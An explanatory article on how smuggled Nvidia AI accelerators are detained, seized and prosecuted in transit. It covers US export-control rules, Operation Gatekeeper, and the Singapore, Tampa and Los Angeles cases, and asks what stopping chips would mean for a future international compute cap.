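# Interdiction and seizure of smuggled AI chips in transit

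## What it means to stop a chip shipment in transit

Interdicting AI chips means physically stopping advanced processors on their way to a buyer who may not lawfully have them. Customs officers, police or export-control agents detain, search, turn back or seize the goods in a warehouse, at an airport, in a port or, at least in principle, at sea. The practice developed around the export controls that the United States has applied to China since October 2022. Smugglers evade those controls by buying through shell companies, falsifying papers and sending the chips through third countries. If states ever made an international agreement to limit computing power for AI, they would also need a way to stop chips that move outside it.

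### The goods

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Smugglers mostly want accelerators designed by the American company Nvidia: the H100 and H200, from its Hopper generation, and the newer and faster B200 and B300, from its Blackwell generation. Most accelerators cross borders already installed in AI servers, computers that commonly hold eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans.

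Nvidia lists its own eight-chip B300 server, in the version with built-in power supplies, at 168 kg unpacked and 207.6 kg packed. The package is about 1.07 m high, 0.71 m wide and 1.18 m long. When running, the server draws 14.5 kilowatts, about as much as six electric kettles. The *SYS-822GS-NB3RT*, a B300 server from the American firm Supermicro (usually "Super Micro" in news reports), is lighter, at 119 kg unpacked and 137 kg packed.

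Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found these servers on offer for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, which implies an American price of about $570,000 to $680,000. At the packed weight Nvidia gives, a server is then worth about $3,000 a kilogram in the United States and about $16,000 a kilogram at the top Chinese price. If air freight costs $10 a kilogram, flying a server adds roughly $2,000, a third of one per cent of its purchase price. On a long route, it also saves weeks during which goods worth half a million dollars would sit in a container. There is therefore little reason to save money by sending the servers by sea.

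The same prices give a rough idea of how much loss a smuggler can bear. Someone who buys at the American price and sells at five times as much recovers the purchase money even after losing four servers in five, leaving aside middlemen, bribes and the risk of prison. But the premium is also evidence that enforcement has some effect, because competing sellers would have driven the price down if getting a B300 server into China were easy.

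### What US law forbids, and to whom

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, requires one for shipments of advanced accelerators to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. US controls still cover them because of the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies to advanced accelerators whatever their destination.

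Licence requirements can still apply after a chip's first sale. A company that sends the chip from one foreign country to another (a re-export) or hands it to a new user inside the same country (an in-country transfer) may need a licence, just as the original exporter did. Hong Kong counts as China under these rules.

The October 2022 controls centred on China as a destination, so a Chinese company could get around them by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since 17 November 2023, addressed this by adding a worldwide licence requirement that depends on where the buyer has its headquarters, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence too. BIS also adjusted the performance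 limits that decide which chips need a licence. Some doubt later arose about whether the headquarters requirement still stood, because the government had announced in May 2025 that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued that January and never enforced. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the headquarters requirement remained in full force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

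In practice, until 19 November 2026, a seller who knew of no onward sale could ship chips without a licence to a genuine company in Malaysia or Singapore that had no Chinese parent. This is largely why smugglers wanted companies there that looked genuine. On that date, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licensing to both countries, as well as to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

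While BIS was tightening the rules for third countries, Washington loosened them for some sales to China. It imposed a licence requirement in April 2025 on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but let some sales resume later that year, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 (roughly, trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits and the B300 is above both.

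Applicants must meet a list of conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment, and a product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The concession covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for applications to send an H200 to China from a third country.

| Chip | US licensing position on China | Situation in late 2026 |
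|---|---|---|
| H20 | Licence needed since April 2025; below both limits of January 2026 | Some sales resumed in 2025 |
| H100, H200 | Case by case from the United States; presumption of denial from anywhere else | Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments; Beijing restricts H200 imports |
| B200, B300 | Presumption of denial | B300 servers on sale in China at several times the US price |

*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, puts Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper products, the line that includes the H200, at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, without saying why. At the time, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

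An officer inspecting chips in transit may not be able to tell from the model alone whether the shipment is legal. H200s in Hong Kong may be there lawfully, so the officer has to find out which route they took and under whose licence. B300s bound for China, however, are almost certainly contraband.

### One server's journey

A B300 server at an assembly plant in Taiwan might be sold on paper to a data-centre company in Southeast Asia when the real buyer is in Shenzhen.

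The manufacturer can stop this shipment by declining the order, and needs no legal power to do so. BIS can stop it by refusing a licence, if the sale needs one, or by warning the manufacturer in writing that sales to this customer require one. The only information available at this point is commercial, namely who placed the order, how many servers it covers and whether the data centre exists. Taiwanese prosecutors described a strict review for every sale of high-end servers, in a document reported by the Associated Press, and said company staff had to make an on-site visit for purchases of more than eight, so an order of eight servers, containing 64 accelerators, would not require a visit.

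The next company in the chain is a distributor, a wholesaler that holds stock and resells it. Its staff can see where a customer's money comes from and how long the customer has been trading, and they can turn away suspicious buyers, such as a month-old firm that wants two hundred servers. Investigators with a warrant, or the local equivalent, can search the distributor's warehouse. This is the most practical place to search because the goods are stationary and in one state's territory. But investigators need grounds for the warrant, and a sealed crate awaiting a delivery that looks lawful doesn't provide them.

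The distributor hands the crate to a freight forwarder, a company that books the flight and prepares the papers. The forwarder knows the declared contents, the weight and the recipient's name, but does not normally look inside. A forwarder that knows of a violation and moves the goods anyway breaks US law. BIS has long told exporters to be suspicious when an order's final destination is a freight forwarder. Customs officers at the departure airport have stronger powers and can open the crate, hold it or order it off the aircraft, but they have very little time to do so. In the United States, for instance, exporters must generally file the details of air cargo only two hours before the flight, compared with 24 hours before loading for sea cargo.

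The server lands at a transit airport, where the smugglers plan to give it new papers and fly it to Hong Kong. This practice, called transshipment, often takes place in a free trade zone, an area of a port or airport where companies may hold and re-export goods with few customs formalities. Only the local authorities can act here. American agents may pass them a tip but cannot open the crate. A breach of US licensing rules is not, by itself, an offence in the transit country, so local officers usually have to find a local offence, such as a false customs declaration.

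Without a tip, their chances are poor. Hong Kong's airport handled about 4.9 million tonnes of cargo in 2024, more than 13,000 tonnes a day, and the packed server weighs a fifth of a tonne. (Had the smugglers chosen a ship, officers could search it in port, but boarding it on the high seas would normally take the consent of the flag state, the country of registration.)

Once the server is in Shenzhen, no American or Southeast Asian officer can seize it. Chinese customs could, and Beijing has shown with the H200 that it will keep chips out for its own reasons, but it has no interest in enforcing an American ban. If the host government agrees, American officials might still visit the data centre named in the paperwork and find that the server isn't there. A more careful smuggler would install the server there first and ship it to China after the inspection.

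The most information about the buyer is available at the start of the shipment's journey, when the sale still looks lawful. Once the diversion is under way, the people with the power to open the crate have only a line on an air waybill and perhaps a few hours. A successful stop therefore depends heavily on getting information from the manufacturer, the distributor or an investigator to the right airport before the flight leaves.

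### Stopping, seizing, prosecuting, checking

News reports tend to conflate several government actions against smuggled chips, only some of which keep the chips from the buyer.

Interdiction in the strict sense happens before delivery. It may go no further than detention, in which officers hold the goods while they make inquiries and then release them. Seizure means taking the goods into custody, and forfeiture means that the state takes ownership through a legal process, often many months later. The chips may therefore still reach the buyer after customs is reported to have "held" a shipment.

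Authorities can also seize chips after delivery, from a data centre or a reseller's storeroom. By then the buyer has been able to use them, possibly for long enough to train a model. And the chips have to be in a country whose government will cooperate, which rules out most chips that have reached China.

Prosecution punishes smugglers and may deter others, but it does not recover smuggled servers. Charges can follow the shipments by a year or more, and the total in an indictment often covers everything the defendants allegedly moved, including what arrived. In a Taiwanese case that the Associated Press reported in August 2026, prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers. Fifty-six of those never left Taiwan and 74 reached China, so counting all 130 as stopped would more than double the true number. Prosecution can also conflict with interdiction, because investigators who want to identify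 a whole smuggling ring have a reason to let a shipment continue.

An end-use check is an official visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in their paperwork. A check does not stop a shipment by itself, but it is useful because officials can act on a bad result by refusing the next licence, warning the manufacturer, or looking out for the buyer's next consignment.

### Why a compute cap would depend on this

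A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that may be gathered or used to train AI models. No such agreement between states exists. One would probably depend on counting AI chips, since a government that knows where nearly all of them are can estimate how much computing power each party has. Any chips missing from the count would provide computing power outside the cap.

The quantities are small by the standards of world trade. According to AsiaOne, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about ten thousand H200s by November 2026. That many accelerators fit into 1,250 eight-chip servers. At the packed weight of Nvidia's B300 server, they would weigh about 260 tonnes, not counting network and cooling equipment, and would fit in three Boeing 777 freighters. Smugglers would spread them over hundreds of consignments.

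A cap would also change what counts as success. The present controls aim to limit China's total computing power, and they can achieve much of that even if a small, steady flow of chips gets through. Under a cap, a party that wanted to cheat would need only enough smuggled chips for one secret project above the limit. Even if a customs service stopped nine shipments in ten, which would be an excellent record, the remaining shipments might together supply enough chips for such a project.

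## Operation Gatekeeper and the chips seized inside the United States

American officers have their widest powers over a shipment while it is still in the United States. Operation Gatekeeper is one of the best-documented uses of these powers. It was an investigation by BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the US immigration and customs service. Prosecutors made it public on 8 December 2025 in a US Department of Justice press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

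Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Benlin Yuan, who runs a Virginia IT company with a Beijing parent, and Fanyue Gong, who owns a Brooklyn technology company, face separate charges over goods that passed through warehouses around New York. Both have pleaded not guilty, and the accounts of what they did are allegations.

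### Hsu's shipments

Hao Global had done no business for ten years when Hsu began buying chips through it, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. He bought them from Lenovo, the Chinese-American computer maker, which has a distribution centre in North Carolina. The Wire China, a news magazine, reviewed the plea agreement in March 2026 and reported that Hsu's first order was for 60 H100 baseboards, for a total of $10.8 million. A baseboard is the circuit board that holds a server's accelerators, usually eight, so the order came to about 480 chips.

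Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so this lie was enough to get him the chips. Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part. *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises sellers to identify the end user even when the customer is American.

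In November 2024 a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. The shipping papers described them as computer servers, and nobody stopped them.

The next buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hsu $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards priced at $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta on 24 February. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the shipping information was wrong and misclassified, but does not explain why the agents inspected the shipment.

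Less than three weeks after the Atlanta detention, Hsu changed his route. On 14 March, Hao Global arranged for another load to leave Lenovo's distribution centre, and it went to a warehouse in New York.

### How agents found the New Jersey warehouse

The most detailed accounts of what happened next are sworn statements by two BIS special agents. Fox (2025, *Criminal Complaint*) set out the case against Yuan, and O'Neill (2025, *Criminal Complaint*) set out the case against Gong.

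On or about 10 May 2025, BIS received information that pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. A representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse told agents that 14 pallets were already there and 26 more were coming. The representative said two "engineers" would arrive on 12 May to inspect them. The complaints do not name the informant. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that someone had reported the chips "out of the goodness of their heart".

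An undercover agent who spoke Mandarin visited on 12 May. He watched two men cover Nvidia's labels with preprinted stickers bearing the name "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One of the men told the agent this was for export and they had better not discuss it further. O'Neill alleges that Gong had hired the men and used a group chat to send them from warehouse to warehouse. One worker told investigators he had done four or five such jobs for Gong.

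When agents returned the next day, stickers on the outer boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. The agents seized everything, including 91 H200 baseboards (holding 728 accelerators in total), 14 boxes of other H200 units, 20 baseboards of the older A100 and 31 Supermicro servers. Fox values the goods at about $30.3 million.

Agents then searched the government's database of export filings. Since 12 March, a New York shipping company had been declaring "adapter groups" and similar goods for export to an air-freight depot near Toronto's airport. In each filing, the company stated that no licence was required and left the export-control classification field blank. The agents also found papers for a March shipment of 23 "Sandkyan" items to Fortune Global. They believe these items were accelerators that reached Hong Kong.

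So the filings had been in a government database for two months. A vague description and a blank field are weak evidence on their own, though they look incriminating in hindsight. Agents examined this company's filings only after the warehouse had led them to it, according to Fox, so the tip mattered more than the filings in this case.

### The ransom and the cover story

The owners did not know the government had their chips. According to Fox, a man working with Fortune Global believed the undercover agent had stolen them. The man offered to pay for their return, and the two agreed on $1 million, about 3 per cent of the chips' value.

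He wanted proof that the chips were still there before he paid. Yuan allegedly found six inspectors, at least four of them employees of his own company, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. On 27 May they opened every box while undercover agents watched. They carried instructions that included photographs of Nvidia boards with SANDKYAN labels. The $1 million then reached a Houston bank account the government had set up, and the next morning three lorries came for the goods. BIS agents also arrived and openly detained the chips.

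The agents seized the chips first and let the owners believe they had been stolen, which avoided the usual choice between stopping a shipment and following it. The ruse gave the agents two more weeks to gather evidence without putting the chips at risk. It will not work often because it depended on an agent who could pass for a thief.

BIS sent a formal detention notice on 3 June to a lawyer who had appeared outside the warehouse. Fox alleges that Yuan and his colleagues then tried to construct a lawful history for the goods. In one version, a Singapore company had bought the chips from an American supplier and sold them to a Colorado company, which leased them to Yuan's firm for use in the United States. The planners wrote in one document that the Colorado company was a shell that could not withstand scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. They had no explanation for 100 of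 the H200 cards.

On 7 June Yuan warned in a voice message that the dates on the documents were wrong and that manipulating them would be obvious. Fox takes this as a sign that Yuan knew his company was not the real customer. A defence lawyer could use the same message to argue that Yuan was resisting the plan, especially since he had earlier asked for a reply based on the facts.

The cover story could have worked because an American company can legally own H200s in New Jersey. The chips become contraband only if someone intends to export them without a licence, and until they leave the country, investigators have to prove that intent. The false labels and the inspectors' instructions were therefore as important to the case as the chips.

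### A pallet booked to Taipei

Agents may have little time to act even with an informant, as a smaller consignment shows. On 28 May, an employee of Yuan's company told BIS that Nvidia chips were being stored in its Virginia office. These were 85 A100s, worth about $663,000. The employee removed the Nvidia labels on instructions from an alleged conspirator, then gave them to the agents.

Agents followed the pallet to a second New Jersey warehouse and visited it on 3 June. The staff said they handled only imports, but the packing slip showed an export to a company in Germany. After the visit, the shipment got a new freight forwarder and new papers, which listed the chips as "PCIE Modules" bound for Taipei. Agents learned of the new booking on 6 June and told the forwarder the same day that the shipment was detained. The flight was due to leave on 8 June.

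### From detention to forfeiture

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind US export controls, lets BIS inspect, search, detain and seize goods that someone is about to export unlawfully. Customs officers may also search outgoing cargo at an international airport or seaport without a warrant. To search an inland warehouse, agents ordinarily need a warrant or the consent of whoever controls it. Neither complaint mentions a search warrant for the New Jersey warehouse, but the logistics company that leased it was already helping the agents.

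During a detention, the owner can recover the goods by producing convincing papers. To seize them, officers need probable cause to believe that someone has exported them unlawfully or is trying to. The two statutes that directly cover such seizures are section 401 of title 22 of the US Code, which originally concerned arms but extends to other articles, and section 1595a(d) of title 19, a customs provision.

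The government begins forfeiture by notifying anyone with a claim to the goods, who may ask for them back or contest the case. If nobody contests, customs can forfeit goods worth up to $500,000 without going to court. Forfeiting more valuable goods requires a judge, and even the 85 A100s were above the limit. Under the customs rules, once the government has shown probable cause, the claimant has to prove that the goods were lawful. No one needs to be convicted, because the case is against the goods. If prosecutors win a conviction under the 2018 act, the court can order forfeiture as part of the sentence.

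Both complaints describe the chips as detained, and the December press release describes them as seized. Neither complaint mentions forfeiture.

The criminal charges follow different statutes:

| Defendant | Main charge | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Smuggling goods out of the country (18 U.S.C. 554), admitted | 10 years |
| Hsu | Unlawful export information activities (13 U.S.C. 305), admitted | 5 years |
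| Yuan | Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4819), denied | 20 years |
| Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle goods (18 U.S.C. 371 and 554), denied | 10 years |

The smuggling statute also covers people who buy, hide or move goods before export, if they know the goods are intended for illegal export. Prosecutors can therefore use it while the chips are still in a warehouse.

### Why $50 million is not an interception rate

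According to the headline of the December press release, the authorities seized more than $50 million in advanced chips. That figure does not show that they caught almost a third of Hsu's $160 million.

The text under the headline describes the $50 million as "Nvidia technologies and cash". The New Jersey goods and the 85 A100s are together worth about $31 million, and the 32 boards from Atlanta add roughly $6 million at the average price of Hsu's order. The remainder, at least $13 million, is cash or goods that prosecutors have not itemised.

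Most of the chips in the $50 million also seem unconnected to Hsu. The few papers agents found with the New Jersey pallets named a Massachusetts retailer and an Australian buyer, not Hao Global. Dividing the chips' value by the total for Hsu's scheme compares two different sets of goods.

The $160 million figure is also problematic because it includes attempts. According to court figures reported by Covering Katy News, Hsu bought or ordered $160.8 million of chips and paid $53 million. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), Nicholas Ganjei, the US Attorney in Houston, says the authorities seized "millions of dollars" of Hsu's chips and kept about $100 million more from going overseas. That $100 million is close to the value of the chips Hsu ordered but never paid for, so most of those chips were probably never in a shipment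 that anyone could intercept.

Several other sums in the case also happen to be near $50 million:

| Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $50 million | Chips and cash seized in the whole operation |
| More than $50 million | Wire transfers from China that helped to fund Hsu's purchases |
| $53 million | What Hsu paid his supplier |
| About $50 million | Prosecutors' estimate of the chips that reached China |

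The wire transfers were money coming into the United States before the chips went out, so they don't measure how much the authorities stopped. A fairer figure for Hsu alone would compare the $6 million of boards detained in Atlanta with the chips he obtained. He paid $53 million, and Fox puts his purchases at $60 million or more, so about a tenth was detained. That figure covers only one smuggler who was caught.

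### The H200 decision and the trial

Hours after prosecutors announced the case, President Trump wrote on social media that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS put the change into its licensing policy the following month. In its release, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas had said that exports of these chips to China were "strictly prohibited".

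The decision did not make the defendants' alleged conduct lawful. They had no licences in 2025, and H200 exports to China still require a licence, so someone who repeated Hsu's scheme today would break the same laws. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, told CyberScoop that prosecutors have to apply the law as it stood at the time, and that a black market leaves the government with no idea who is using the chips.

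A jury may be harder to persuade, because Ganjei had said that the country controlling these chips would control AI, and Trump then agreed to sell them. Lawyers for one of the two defendants argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to hand over internal White House communications and indicated that he would dismiss the case if it refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the department, suggested that prosecutors could call a licensing officer to explain that Trump's remarks had not changed the rules in force at the time. This seems a good legal answer, because a decision in December could not have affected what anyone believed in May.

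Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt withdrew his demand on 15 June. The trial was due to begin that day, but he had postponed it without setting a new date. The court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, but there has been no public report of a sentence. Hsu had agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his term.

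Officers at an American airport can tell licensed H200s from smuggled ones fairly easily, because BIS issues the licences and can check its own records, as it did for the New Jersey goods. A customs officer in a transit country has to ask Washington, and may not have time.

Legal sales might also have reduced the demand for smuggled H200s, but within days of the announcement David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that China was rejecting the chip, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Beijing's later restrictions and Nvidia's halt to licensed shipments have left smugglers with little legal competition, and the decision never covered Blackwell chips. Prosecutors have continued to bring cases. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an arrest on 1 October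 over servers worth almost twice as much as everything Hsu had tried to buy.

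## Prosecutions over chips sent on through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

The chips that agents seized in Operation Gatekeeper had not yet left the United States. Investigators often learn about a server that has reached Singapore or Malaysia only after someone has sent it on. One prosecution in Singapore and two in the United States concern goods that allegedly took such a route from 2023 onwards. The authorities have reported stopping any of the goods in only one of these cases, in Tampa, Florida.

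### Singapore's 917 servers

Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip about servers leaving for Malaysia. Officers raided premises on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, told reporters on 3 March that the tip had not come from any government (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). The American manufacturers Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Shanmugam thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but he did not know how many there were or whether Malaysia was their final destination.

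Two of the men, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were the chief executive and the head of sales of Aperia, a group of Singapore technology companies. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors later also charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim. The main allegation, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), is that Wei, Woon and Lim lied to Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. They allegedly said an Aperia company would be the end user, meaning the company that would operate the servers. Li allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that his company would keep the servers it bought and lease them to others.

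In November 2026 police brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. He held senior posts at Superphi and NJ Global Financial, which bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight accelerators, the companies bought more than 7,300 chips. At about $280,000 each, the price a California dealer allegedly paid in the same period, the servers would have cost roughly $260 million. Aperia may also have sold servers to other buyers.

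Investigators have publicly traced the servers only as far as Malaysia. The assets police listed in July 2026 were a house worth about S$55 million, which they barred its owner from selling, and about S$1 million in bank accounts. The list included no servers. Prosecutors say Wei spent more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds on the house (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

Wei faces 11 charges, and he and the Aperia companies are contesting all of them. Their lawyers have asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and the difficulty of complying with several countries' rules at once. This argument is weaker against a fraud charge than it might be against an export-control charge, because changes in US rules don't explain why a buyer would name the wrong end user, although they could be relevant to whether anyone meant to deceive. By 13 November 2026 prosecutors had charged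 five people and six companies, and the press had reported no verdict.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, a position the Ministry of Home Affairs restates in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It does expect companies to take such controls into account, and its officials have joined American officials in explaining the US rules to local businesses. But to act over a diverted server, police have to find a breach of Singapore law.

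Singapore's prosecutions are based on what the buyers told their suppliers. Shanmugam described fraud as making a false statement that leads someone to act in a way they otherwise would not. US controls give manufacturers a strong reason to ask who will use a server and to refuse the order if the user is a company in China. A Singapore buyer who claims to be the end user while planning to resell the servers has tricked the manufacturer into a sale. This can be fraud even if the servers never reach China. The offence Shanmugam cited, in section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the US Export Control Reform Act.

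Speaking to reporters in March 2025, Shanmugam focused on the possibility that the buyers had defrauded Singapore's own agencies by misstating the servers' final destination in customs documents. The charges that police described in 2026 instead concern statements to the suppliers. These charges are probably easier to prove, because prosecutors may need only records of Aperia's sales to other companies, some of them nearby, to show that it was not the end user. Proving that a declared destination was false would require knowing where the servers went after Malaysia.

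The charges against Shi apply the same idea to the next buyer. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the 917 servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud. Buying such goods is a money-laundering offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison on each charge. Prosecutors can therefore pursue a company further along the chain even if it made no statements to the manufacturer.

The approach depends on the supplier having been deceived. If the supplier's own managers know where the servers are going, a buyer's false statement does not induce them to do anything. In the largest American diversion case, for example, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Supermicro, who has pleaded not guilty. Singapore could still prosecute a false customs declaration in such a case, but it would again have to prove the real destination.

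Most of the servers that companies in Singapore pay for never enter the country. Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that the products Nvidia physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue. The rest of what it billed to Singapore entities was not shipped there. Singapore customs officers can't inspect a crate that flies from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if a Singapore company is the buyer on paper.

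When goods pass through Singapore, it needs evidence from the countries they came from and went to next. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," Shanmugam said, and he had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

A shortage of foreign evidence has also hampered the inquiries into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, puts the value of the shipments that allegedly went to Chinese firms at over $7.5 billion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls, and neither government has announced criminal charges against it. Singapore opened an inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. It learned of the US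 interest only when BIS officials made an end-use check at the company that June. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that Washington, despite repeated requests, gave limited help in obtaining its records. In February 2026 police concluded that they had insufficient evidence against Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, over the declarations, but barred her from returning to Singapore for giving them inaccurate information about her role. The inquiry into the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Indonesian officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found server racks with no accelerators in them, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there but does not show where they went. On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, so the company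 now needs permission to obtain US exports and will probably be refused, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### A property company in Tampa

Janford Realtor presented itself as a property business. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors say it never completed a property deal and acted as the buyer of accelerators bound for China. Gregory Kehoe, the US Attorney in Tampa, called the company "a complete front".

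On 19 November 2025, agents arrested four people charged with conspiring to export Nvidia processors to China illegally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Hon Ning Ho, who controlled Janford, lived in Tampa, as did Jing Chen. Cham Li lived in California. Brian Raymond, of Huntsville, Alabama, owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's processors, according to Fortune (2025). OODA Loop identifies the distributor as Bitworks.

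Bitworks allegedly obtained the goods lawfully and sold them to Janford. Like Hsu's first purchase from Lenovo, this sale took place inside the United States and needed no export licence. *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, from FOX 13 News, reports that Janford then sent the goods to other front companies in Malaysia and Thailand. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, but prosecutors in Tampa accuse Bitworks' owner of taking part in the smuggling. If they are right, the person best placed to refuse the order was one of the smugglers, so better customer checks by Bitworks would not have helped.

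The Edge Singapore reports that prosecutors counted four separate exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted the third and fourth before they were complete. OODA Loop's list of the goods also includes H100s, H200s and ten supercomputers made by HPE, an American computer manufacturer. Since the first two exports consisted of A100s, the supercomputers and the more capable H100s and H200s were presumably in the two that law enforcement disrupted.

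OODA Loop puts the total value of the transactions at about $3.89 million, which seems too low for everything on its list. The A100s in Operation Gatekeeper were priced at about $7,800 each. At that price, the 400 that reached China would alone be worth $3.1 million, leaving less than $800,000 for ten supercomputers and the H200s. The figure may count money the defendants received and leave out some of the equipment, so it is a poor basis for estimating what share of the goods, by value, officers stopped.

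EconoTimes still described the conduct in Tampa as an allegation on 1 December 2026. Its summary mentions guilty pleas and judgments across five American cases, but does not say whether any involved the Tampa defendants.

### Greg Lui's orders

The Los Angeles case is much larger. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses Greg Lui of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a technology company in City of Industry, California. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later.

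Prosecutors allege that Lui and others used EarthMade to buy restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exported them to China without the required US licences. The group allegedly provided false documents naming end users and destinations permitted under US rules. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order from the indictment, in which Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged for their shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer based in China.

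The order averaged about $280,000 a server. If that price was typical, $300 million would have bought a little over 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 accelerators at eight to a server. That is nearly as many as the roughly 10,000 H200s that several large Chinese internet companies each had by November 2026, though Lui's accelerators may have been older models. The Justice Department has not named the manufacturer of the servers.

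Kovar does not mention officers stopping any shipment. If the conspirator told the Malaysian official the truth, the 27 servers reached China, and prosecutors describe the rest of the $300 million as smuggled too. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, which is more specific than saying the buyer was in China.

The charges are conspiracy to violate US export-control law, conspiracy to launder money, and smuggling goods out of the country. Each conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling charge up to 10. Lui was due to make his first court appearance shortly after his arrest. The case is at an early stage, and the claims in the indictment remain allegations.

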